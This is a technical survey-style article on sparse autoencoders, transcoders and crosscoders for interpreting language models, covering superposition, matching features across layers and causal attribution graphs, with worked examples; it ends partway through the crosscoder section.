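# Sparse Dictionaries at Every Layer of a Neural Network and the Links Between Their Features

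## Activations, superposition and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a technique for analysing neural networks. It rewrites the vectors of numbers inside a network as sums of a few features, taken from a large set (the dictionary) that an algorithm learns from examples. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal steps that turn a network's input into its output. It is older than language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to work on sparse coding that began in the 1990s.

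At first, researchers mostly applied sparse dictionaries to language models one layer at a time. Later methods learn features at every layer and link them to features in later layers, with the aim of tracing a computation from start to finish. A competing approach decomposes the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token at each position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal structure. For each token, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which has the same length at every layer. In Pythia-70M, a small open model often used in this research, this vector contains 512 numbers.

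Each layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it, usually in two steps. Attention moves information between positions: it computes a weight for each earlier token and brings in a blend of what those tokens' vectors contain. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one number per neuron, applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out some rescaling steps, a layer computes

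$$x' = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{MLP}(x').$$

After the last layer, a matrix turns the residual stream vector into a score for every possible next token. An activation is the vector for one token at a given point in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 5 or the MLP's neurons in layer 2.

### Why neurons are poor units

Activations are hard to interpret one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. Individual coordinates of the residual stream are even harder to interpret, because they have no special status. Rotating the whole space and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from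 it would give the same model with different coordinates.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Three features in two dimensions are enough to show how it works. Give each feature a direction of length one, with the three directions spaced evenly like the corners of an equilateral triangle:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

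If feature 1 alone is active with strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). We can read the features back by taking the dot product of the activation with each direction, which gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative readings are interference, which a ReLU removes. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right features are recovered at half their strength. If all three are active, the directions cancel and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore depends on sparsity. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, only about 1% of the tokens with an active feature have more than one. Single coordinates are ambiguous, since a value of −0.5 in the first coordinate could mean feature 2 or feature 3.

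Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained a network to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. With dense features, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. The number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room. Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this would carry over to real networks. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), theoretical work now mainly concerns how wide a layer must be for features to be readable despite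 interference, and what sort of decoder can read them.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training networks without superposition, but gave this up because training to predict text can favour neurons that respond to several features even without superposition. In a toy example, a network has one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive features, each followed by a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two. The remaining option was to take an ordinary network and decompose its activations after training.

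### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with one hidden layer that reconstructs an activation from a few active features. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ features, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, it computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. Feature $i$ has a direction it reads (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), a direction it writes (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and an activation strength $f_i$. In the original version, training minimises

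$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activation strengths.

Suppose an SAE has learned the three triangle directions and uses them in both its encoder and its decoder. Each feature has an encoder bias of −0.2, and there is no decoder bias. A token has the activation $x = (2.0,\ 0.3)$.

| Feature | Dot product with x | After the bias | After the ReLU |
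|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 2 | −0.74 | −0.94 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.26 | −1.46 | 0 |

Only feature 1 is active, so the reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) = (1.8, 0). The error is (0.2, 0.3), and its squared length is 0.13. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty is 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72, so the loss is 0.13 + 0.72 = 0.85.

A stronger method could search for the best sparse combination for every activation, but exact search is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues also avoided strong methods because such methods might recover features that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP, so it should have roughly the same ability to separate features.

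### Four ways to keep the features few

The L1 penalty in the loss above pushes most features to zero, but it also grows with the strength of the features that stay active. In the worked example, a strength of 2.0 reconstructs $x$ best, but it gives a loss of 0.09 + 0.80 = 0.89, worse than the 0.85 for 1.8. Training under L1 therefore shrinks every active feature below the strength that gives the best reconstruction. The decoder columns also need a fixed length, or the SAE could lower its penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns.

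TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest features on each token. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied it to GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. BatchTopK, from *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so a complicated token may use more features than a simple one. Outside training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch limit.

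JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) combined it with a penalty on the number of active features, regardless of their strength. This count provides no gradient for training, so they estimated one from the values close to each threshold. On activations from Google's Gemma 2 9B model, they found that JumpReLU's reconstructions were at least as good as TopK's at equal sparsity, and often slightly better. In the triangle example, without the bias, TopK with $K = 1$ and JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 both leave feature 1 at 2.0.

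### Measuring a dictionary

L0 is the average number of features active on one token, and researchers nearly always consider it together with a measure of accuracy. A common measure is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the worked example were zero, the unexplained share for that token would be 0.13 out of 4.09, or about 3%. In practice, researchers compute this ratio over many tokens.

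Some features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they found that up to 90% of a dictionary's features died. They reduced this to 7% in an SAE with 16 million features, partly by adding a loss term that trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. Dead features matter when comparing dictionary sizes, because a dictionary can have far fewer features in use than its nominal size.

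A small reconstruction error may still distort information that later layers use. The usual test replaces the original activation with its reconstruction, runs the later layers, and checks how the predictions change. The rise in cross-entropy measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the actual next token. KL divergence compares the new predictions with the original ones, so it also captures changes that cancel out in the average cross-entropy.

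These numbers can look very different depending on how a paper reports them. Many papers report the share of loss recovered, on a scale where 0% means replacing the activation with zeros and 100% means leaving it unchanged. Zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this scale. The 16-million-feature SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2%, yet GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Good reconstruction also does not guarantee useful features. An unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation, which would give perfect reconstruction at an L0 of 1 but no insight into the model.

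### The first dictionaries for language models

Two papers first applied SAEs to language models in 2023, both using the L1 penalty. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) worked mainly on the residual streams of two small Pythia models. They had a language model write a description of each feature and then try to predict the feature's activations from it. SAE features scored higher on this test than neurons or principal components, although the advantage shrank in the later layers. The reconstructions were rough, and substituting them for the original activations at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) from 25 to 40, which is an increase of about 0.47 in cross-entropy.

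Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 features, 168 of them dead, and recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to the loss. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. No single neuron responded similarly. In a blinded test, one of the authors rated a sample of features and neurons for interpretability, on a scale where scores above 8 counted as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons.

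For a dictionary at every layer, it matters whether activations are sparse throughout the network. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) examined all layers of four small versions of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Every layer looked sparse by their measure, most of all the embedding layer at the start. Sparsity fell towards the middle and rose again near the end, which suggests that a fixed L0 may suit some layers better than others.

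Later results have been more mixed. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review two large evaluations from 2025 in which SAEs did worse than simple baselines at detecting a given concept and at steering a model towards one. After these evaluations, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its SAE research. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs still work well when nobody knows the relevant concepts beforehand. Tracing a computation through a network is mostly work of this kind, so the poor results on known concepts are weaker evidence against using SAEs for it.

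### Persistence and causation

An SAE for layer 5 lists the features present there. It is trained only on that layer's activations, so it doesn't show which attention or MLP computation produced a feature or how later layers use it. A second SAE at layer 6 gives another list of features but doesn't show how they relate to those at layer 5.

One possible relation between features is persistence, where the same feature appears again at the next layer. This should be common in the residual stream because layers only add to it, so a direction written at layer 2 remains at layer 3 unless something cancels it. The other relation is causation, where one feature helps produce another. For example, features for an open bracket and a year might together cause an MLP to write a new feature that predicts a closing bracket.

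Cunningham and colleagues traced the causes of a closing-bracket feature in the last layer of a small model. They took 20 contexts in which it was strongly active, removed the features of the previous layer one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal reduced the closing-bracket feature's activation. Repeating the procedure on the top-ranked features gave a tree of causes back through the layers. Many features in successive layers of the tree responded to similar things in the text, and often pointed in similar directions.

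Their test cannot distinguish a feature passed on from an earlier layer from a new feature computed from it. If a feature passes unchanged from layer 4 to layer 5, removing it at layer 4 also removes it at layer 5, so the measured effect is large even though layer 5 has computed nothing new. Comparing the features' directions is not conclusive either, because a layer could erase a feature and write it again in the same direction, or carry its content over into a different one. Separating the two cases requires either a reliable way to match features between dictionaries or a dictionary that models the step between layers, such as a transcoder, which predicts an MLP's output from its input.

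## Separate autoencoders at every layer, linked after training

The simplest way to cover a whole network is to train an independent SAE at every layer and look for links between the features afterwards. Training needs no new method, and researchers can use SAEs that are already published. However, the features are difficult to match across layers because each SAE learns them in an arbitrary order. Feature 300 at layer 5, for example, has no particular relation to feature 300 at layer 6.

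### Public suites

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use published suites. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. It includes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter models at three sites: inside attention, at the MLP's output, and on the residual stream after the layer. Their widths (the number of features in one SAE) range from about 16,000 to about a million, although only a few layers have the widest ones. The suite contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features. The 2-billion-parameter model has 26 layers, so the narrowest SAEs at each site have 26 × 3 × 16,384, or about 1.3 million, features in total.

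Llama Scope, also from 2024, covers all 32 layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, plus a transcoder for each MLP. Each comes in two widths, 32,768 and 131,072 features, for a total of 256 dictionaries and about 21 million features. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. It has SAEs at the same three kinds of site, with up to about a million features each, as well as transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers.

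Mismatched vector sizes and uneven sparsity affect how well the layers of the first Gemma Scope can be linked. Its attention SAEs decompose a vector of 2,048 numbers, while the residual stream has 2,304, so their directions can't be compared directly. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained their own attention SAEs for this reason in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*. In *Mechanistic Permutability*, Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features each. The L0 they list for these SAEs varies between 59 and 141 over the first five layers, then stays between 68 and 83 for the next twenty.

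### Matching by direction

Every layer of a transformer adds to the same residual stream, so a direction at layer 5 can be compared with a direction at layer 6. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of the two directions when each has length one. It is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The simplest matching method compares a feature's decoder direction with every decoder direction in the other dictionary and picks the feature with the highest cosine similarity. It uses only the SAEs' weights, so it doesn't require running any text through the model.

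Suppose each of two layers has three features, with these cosines between them:

| | Layer 6: open bracket | Layer 6: year | Layer 6: closing bracket due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5: open bracket | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Layer 5: open bracket in code | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Layer 5: year | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Picking the largest value in each row matches both bracket features of layer 5 to the same layer 6 feature, and the year feature to its counterpart. No layer 5 feature is matched to "closing bracket due". This is a reasonable description if layer 6 merges the two bracket features and creates "closing bracket due" as a new feature.

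One-to-one assignment allows each feature only one partner. With three features there are six possible assignments, and the best one has the highest total cosine. Here the best assignment totals 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 2.05 and pairs "open bracket in code" with "closing bracket due". These two features have little in common and are paired only because the other features are matched with each other. The second-best assignment pairs "open bracket in code" with "open bracket" and totals 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 2.00, so a small change in the SAEs could reverse the result.

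Balagansky and colleagues developed SAE Match, which finds a one-to-one assignment for dictionaries with thousands of features. It looks for the reordering $P$ of layer B's features that minimises the total squared distance to layer A's:

$$\min_{P} \sum_{i} \lVert d_i^{A} - d_{P(i)}^{B} \rVert^2.$$

For directions of length one, each squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so minimising the total is the same as maximising the sum of cosines. Standard algorithms for assignment problems find the best reordering without trying every one. The full method also compares encoder weights, but decoder weights alone worked about equally well in their tests, while encoder weights alone gave poor matches.

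SAE Match also accounts for differences in scale between layers. In Gemma 2, the norm of the residual stream grows through the layers, and the JumpReLU thresholds grow with it. Before matching, the method multiplies each feature's decoder direction by the feature's threshold, divides the encoder weights by the same number, and sets the threshold to 1. This step, called folding, leaves the SAE's output unchanged. For example, a feature with a threshold of 2 and an activation of 6 adds 6 times its unit-length decoder direction to the output. After folding, its activation is 3 and its direction has length 2, so it adds the same vector.

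Folding can change the assignment. If "open bracket in code" at layer 5 and "open bracket" at layer 6 have thresholds of 2, and all the other features have thresholds of 1, the method maximises the sum of the cosines after multiplying each by the thresholds of its two features. The assignment that was best before folding scores 1.9 + 0.4 + 0.9 = 3.2, and the one that was second best scores 3.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 4.4, because it pairs the two features with large thresholds. On Gemma 2, folding improved the matches, both when a language model compared the descriptions of paired features and when Balagansky and colleagues measured how often paired features were active together.

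### Matching by activation pattern

Another way to match two features is to compare the text on which they are active. A simple version correlates their activation strengths over many tokens. This requires running the model on a large sample of text, but it doesn't depend on whether the two layers use similar directions for the same content.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) compares features by the contexts in which they are most active. For each feature, the method takes the tokens with the highest activation strengths and weights each token in proportion to its strength. It represents all the tokens by their activations at one layer, even those that come from features at another layer, so each feature becomes a set of weighted points in the same space. To compare two features, the method finds the way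 of moving one set's weight onto the other that minimizes the total of weight times distance moved. This minimum is called the Wasserstein distance, and finding it is an optimal transport problem.

For example, suppose "open bracket in code" at layer 5 has strengths 3 and 1 on tokens s and t, so its weights are 0.75 and 0.25. "Open bracket" at layer 6 has strength 2 on tokens s and u, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Token u is 4 units from s and 1 unit from t, and s and t are 3.5 units apart. The plan with the smallest total of weight times distance moved leaves 0.5 at s, moves 0.25 from s to u (0.25 × 4 = 1), and moves 0.25 from t to u (0.25 × 1 = 0.25). The distance between the two features is the total, 1.25. Moving weight from t to u adds little to it because the model represents those tokens similarly, which a count of shared tokens would miss.

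Because the weights are proportions, multiplying all of a feature's strengths by the same number leaves the distance unchanged. Cao and colleagues also prove that if sampling error shifts every distance by at most ε, the nearest feature stays the nearest as long as it is closer than the next candidate by more than 2ε. Matches with smaller margins are uncertain, and the plain cosine method doesn't flag them.

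### How match quality falls with distance

Balagansky and colleagues matched features across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and had a language model compare the written descriptions of matched features. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, similarity declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked almost as well as matching directly over short distances, but the results of the two methods diverged over longer distances.

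Before layer 10, hardly any matched features had the same description. This could be because early features change quickly or because the early SAEs have uneven L0. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations much better. They also suggested that early features may be more polysemantic, which would make their descriptions hard to compare. The early matches still had some value, since the paired features were sometimes active together.

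They also tested the matches by skipping layers. They encoded the activation with one layer's SAE, reordered the features according to the matching, and decoded them with the next layer's SAE. From layer 10 onwards, the model's predictions got only slightly worse. But passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without any matching worked about equally well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The result is weaker evidence for the matching than it seems, because one layer changes the residual stream so little that the test hardly distinguishes a good match from no match.

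Cao and colleagues compared the three methods using residual-stream SAEs on GPT-2 and Gemma Scope's MLP-output SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. For each pair of layers, they sampled 100 feature pairs and had a language model judge from descriptions of the two features whether they were similar. The table gives the percentage judged similar.

| Model and layers | Optimal transport | Cosine | SAE Match |
|---|---|---|---|
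| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

On GPT-2's residual stream, optimal transport and cosine are nearly tied for neighbouring layers, and every method does badly over six layers or more. Chaining makes this worse, lowering cosine matches between layers 5 and 11 from 20.0% to 7.8%. On Gemma's MLP outputs, cosine does poorly even for neighbouring layers. This is unsurprising because an MLP's output contains only what that MLP adds, so features at two MLPs may respond to the same text while writing quite different directions.

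The scores are somewhat biased toward optimal transport, because the language model wrote its descriptions from the tokens on which the features are active, and the method uses the same information to match features. Cao and colleagues also ran a less circular test, in which they substituted matched features into the model. The differences were tiny. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, cross-entropy was 2.74784 with optimal transport and 2.74774 with cosine. Optimal transport therefore finds features that respond to similar text, but there is little evidence that its matches also play the same part in the model's computation.

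They ran another test on features for adding two digits. They could read each feature's meaning from a plot of its activation on all 100 sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. Volunteers who did not know which method had produced each match preferred the matches from optimal transport. The features all came from the same MLP layer, so comparing directions across layers did not cause the difference.

### How features persist, appear and vanish

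Laptev and colleagues used cosine matching to investigate where each residual-stream feature comes from. They compared the feature's decoder direction with those in dictionaries trained on the residual stream after the previous layer, the current layer's attention output and the current layer's MLP output. The largest cosine similarity in each dictionary was the feature's score for that dictionary.

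| Best cosine with the previous residual stream | Best cosine with the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed on from the previous layer |
| High | High | Passed on and modified |
| Low | High | Newly written at this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by single matches |

Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a feature-flow graph, which traces a feature back through the network and shows where attention or MLPs contributed to it. In the bracket example, "year" at layer 6 has a predecessor with a cosine of 0.90, so the method would classify it as passed on unless a feature of the MLP's output also matched it closely. "Closing bracket due" has a best cosine of only 0.35 with the previous layer, so the method would classify it as new if a feature of the MLP's output had a cosine of 0.9 with it.

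To check these labels, Laptev and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on four datasets and recorded whether the matched predecessors of active features were also active. Up to about layer 5, many features had no active predecessor, or had one only in the previous residual stream. The proportions were fairly steady from layer 6 to layer 15. From layer 16, a growing share of features came only from the previous residual stream, and after layer 18 the share coming from the MLP fell, so the last layers added few new features.

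Laptev and colleagues rarely found attention to be a source. They warned that their attention SAEs might be responsible, although a similar pattern in Llama Scope suggests otherwise. Their method traces features backwards, so it gives better evidence about features appearing than about features vanishing. A feature can have a close predecessor at every step and still drift over several layers, which would fit the five-layer persistence that Balagansky and colleagues found.

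### From similarity to cause

A high cosine shows only that two features write similar directions. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, point out that cosine similarity doesn't test whether the features are active on the same tokens or whether one changes the other. It can also miss real causes, because two features that each have a low cosine with a later feature can activate it together.

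In the bracket example, suppose "closing bracket due" reads the same direction that it writes and has a threshold of 1. If "open bracket" at layer 5 is active with strength 2, it contributes 2 × 0.30 = 0.6, and "year" at the same strength contributes 2 × 0.35 = 0.7. Neither is enough alone, but together they total 1.3 and activate the feature, even though cosine matching would reject both as predecessors.

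The most direct causal test is ablation, which means removing features one at a time, as Cunningham and colleagues did to trace their closing-bracket feature. Laptev and colleagues removed a target feature's matched predecessors and checked whether the target switched off. In the residual stream, removing the closest match switched it off much more often than removing one chosen at random from the five closest. For predecessors in attention and the MLP, the choice made little difference, so cosine similarity is less informative about causes there.

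Ablation needs a new run for every feature on every prompt. Gradients give an approximation for many features at once. Let $d_i$ be the direction that earlier feature $i$ writes, $f_i$ its strength, and $e_j$ the direction that later feature $j$ reads. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the layer's output with respect to its input. Removing feature $i$ changes the reading of feature $j$ by approximately

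$$-f_i\, (e_j \cdot J d_i).$$

Because a layer adds its output to the residual stream, $J$ is the identity matrix plus the derivatives of attention and the MLP, which we can call $J_{\text{layer}}$. The effect of one unit of feature $i$ therefore has two parts:

$$e_j \cdot J d_i = e_j \cdot d_i + e_j \cdot J_{\text{layer}}\, d_i.$$

The first part travels straight along the residual stream and the second goes through the layer's computation. This can partly separate persistence from causation. However, the split relies on the gradient, which only describes the effect of very small changes. If a feature keeps an MLP neuron just above zero, removing the feature can turn the neuron off, which the gradient will not predict.

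### What the autoencoders miss

Because later layers may use what an SAE leaves out, researchers write each activation as

$$x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i d_i + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error. With the error included, the equation is exact and the model's output doesn't change. A causal graph can treat $\varepsilon$ as an extra node, called an error node, and estimate its effects in the same way as a feature's. A large effect from an error node means that the features leave part of the computation unexplained.

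*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how much information passes through the SAE reconstruction errors in Pythia-70M. The study removed or weakened single features at layer 3 and predicted how the features at layer 5 would change. One prediction used the exact changes in the layer 4 features but ignored any change in the layer 4 reconstruction error. Its median prediction error was 0.996, on a scale where 0 is perfect and predicting no change scores 1. A gradient that carried the whole activation through both layers had a prediction error of 0.053. Although the layer 4 SAE explained about 85% of the variance, its features alone carried almost none of the usable information about these small changes. A graph that spans several layers therefore needs links into its error nodes as well as out of them.

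### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks, Rager and colleagues combined these steps into a method for explaining a particular behaviour, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used SAEs for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. For one of their tasks, subject-verb agreement, they measured how much higher the model scored the correct verb form than the wrong one. They paired each prompt with a second version that had the opposite answer, for instance with a plural subject instead of a singular one.

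They estimated each feature's effect by multiplying the change in its strength between the two prompts by the gradient of the verb preference with respect to that strength. If a feature for plural nouns falls from 3 to 0 and the gradient is 0.4, its estimated effect is −1.2. Where a single gradient was too inaccurate, they averaged gradients at several points between the two values (integrated gradients). They kept the features and error nodes with effects above a threshold, then estimated the links between them in a similar way. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

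Later attribution graphs built on transcoders use the same combination of gradients and error nodes. These graphs can contain hundreds of nodes, so researchers often group related features into supernodes by hand. Cao and colleagues automated this grouping using their measure of distance between features. To test it, they divided each circuit of 200 features into 20 groups. A language model described a group from half of its members, then tried to pick out another member from a mixed set. It succeeded 64% of the time on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 62% for groups based on SAE Match and 55% for groups based on cosine similarity. On GPT-2, all three methods scored between 72% and 74%.

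### Features near the cutoff

Gradients cause a further problem for TopK SAEs, which keep only the $K$ features with the largest readings. A gradient describes how the readings of the active features change, but it doesn't account for changes in which features are active. For example, take an SAE with $K = 2$ and three features with readings of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.9, so that the third is inactive. If removing an earlier feature lowers the second reading from 2.0 to 1.8, the second feature becomes inactive and the third becomes active with a strength of 1.9. A standard attribution graph predicts a change of −0.2 in the second feature and none in the third, but the actual changes are −2.0 and +1.9.

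Li calls a feature's distance from a change of selection its margin. An active feature's margin is its reading minus the highest inactive reading, which is 2.0 − 1.9 = 0.1 for the second feature. An inactive feature's margin is its reading minus the lowest active reading, which is 1.9 − 2.0 = −0.1 for the third. A feature's reading must also be positive for it to be active. In this example, a change of 0.2 was enough to swap the second and third features.

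Such swaps are common. Li examined five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Removing one active feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In those cases, the features that entered or left the active set accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared size of the change. In a comparable pair of SAEs with ordinary ReLUs, features crossing zero accounted for only 5%, because a ReLU feature's strength rises continuously from zero. JumpReLU features jump at their thresholds, so Gemma Scope may have a similar problem, although Li did not measure it.

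He proposed the margin graph, which adds the predicted changes to all the readings, including those of inactive features, and then selects the top $K$ again. On one public pair from Pythia-70M, this cut the median error in the predicted strengths from 0.739 to 0.121. The method has limited practical use for single interventions, because rerunning the layer gives the exact answer. For 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the layer took 2.9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, while the margin graph took 10.3.

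More accurate feature predictions did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. Li inserted the predicted strengths at layer 4 and measured the effect on subject-verb agreement, holding the SAE's reconstruction error at its value before the intervention. The average prediction error was 0.285 for the margin graph, 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features swap, their decoded contributions change more than the model's activation does. A change in the reconstruction error cancels the excess, but not when that error is held fixed. Many of the swaps therefore seem to come from how the SAE divides up an activation, with little change in the activation itself.

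### The same graph from different training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn partly different features, so graphs built from different pairs of SAEs may also differ. To test how much of a graph stays the same across training runs, Li trained SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M eight times, each with 16,384 features per layer and $K = 32$. Six runs used different random seeds. The other two started from the same weights but used different data orders.

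For each run, the complete graph at a token is the matrix

$$W = E J D,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the directions that layer 3 features write and the rows of $E$ are the directions that layer 4 features read. Each entry gives the effect of one layer 3 feature on the reading of one layer 4 feature. $J$ belongs to the model and is the same for every run. Suppose that a matrix $M$ builds the directions written in run A out of those written in run B, so that $D_A = D_B M$. Suppose also that a matrix $N$ does the same for the directions read, so that $E_A = N E_B$. Substituting both into the formula for run A's graph gives

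$$W_A = N W_B M.$$

The graph of run B then determines the graph of run A. In practice the directions fit only approximately, so Li measured how well run B's graph reproduced run A's. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the squared size of the error to the squared size of the graph being reproduced. A perfect copy scores 1 and an empty graph scores 0.

Li first matched directions one-to-one, so that each direction in run A had at most one counterpart in run B. This reproduced 0.22 of the reference graph's squared norm on average across 30 combinations of different seeds. He then wrote each direction in run A as a sum of up to 32 directions from run B, with positive coefficients, which raised the score to 0.57. Random combinations of the same number of directions scored almost zero, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the improvement. For the two runs that started from the same weights, the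 one-to-one matching scored 0.35 and the sums scored 0.64.

Graphs from different runs are hard to compare feature by feature, because only 20% of the layer 3 directions had a single close counterpart in another run, meaning a cosine of about 0.9 or more. Another 51% needed a combination of several directions, and 29% had no close fit even with 32. Of the directions that layer 4 features read, 76% had no close fit. Different runs often spread the same content over different sets of features, and some of that content had no good equivalent within the limits Li set.

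Keeping only the active features causes further losses. A graph for one prompt normally includes only active features, so Li repeated the test on the part of run A's graph that connects them. The combinations reproduced 0.85 of that part when they could use all of run B's features, but 0.47 when they could use only the features that were active in run B.

The missing features were mostly close to the cutoff. Adding back the 10% of inactive features nearest the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random 10% recovered 11%. Suppose an active feature in run A corresponds to a combination of two features in run B, one ranked 20th on a token and the other 35th. With $K = 32$, run B's graph contains only the first, so it omits part of the connection even though both runs describe the same activation. Publishing the readings of features just below the cutoff would make graphs from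 different runs easier to compare.

Li trained the SAEs on 200 million activations, far fewer than the 8.2 billion tokens used for the public Pythia SAEs. The share of features with close counterparts in SAEs trained from other seeds was still rising with training, so longer training might increase it further. The test also covered only one pair of layers in a very small model.

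## Crosscoders: one dictionary for all layers

If a feature enters the residual stream at layer 3 and stays there until layer 12, ten separate SAEs will learn ten copies of it. A causal graph then has ten nodes for one feature, joined by links that show only that the feature persists from layer to layer. A crosscoder is a single sparse dictionary whose features read from and write to several layers, so one feature can replace all ten copies.

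Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They asked readers to treat the note as preliminary, like results shown at a lab meeting. In their example, features 1 and 2 are present at five successive layers, and MLPs combine them into feature 3, which is present at the last three of those layers. Per-layer SAEs would need 5 + 5 + 3 = 13 features to describe this, while an ideal crosscoder would need three.

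Lindsey and colleagues had a second reason for studying layers together. Two neighbouring MLPs can work almost in parallel, each computing part of the same feature. They call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one MLP's output would then find only a fragment of the feature. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* found no published limit on how many features a network could store through cross-layer superposition.

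### Architecture and loss

For one token, let $x^1, \dots, x^L$ be the activations at $L$ layers. A crosscoder computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l} W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{l} = W_{\text{dec}}^{l}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}^{l}.$$

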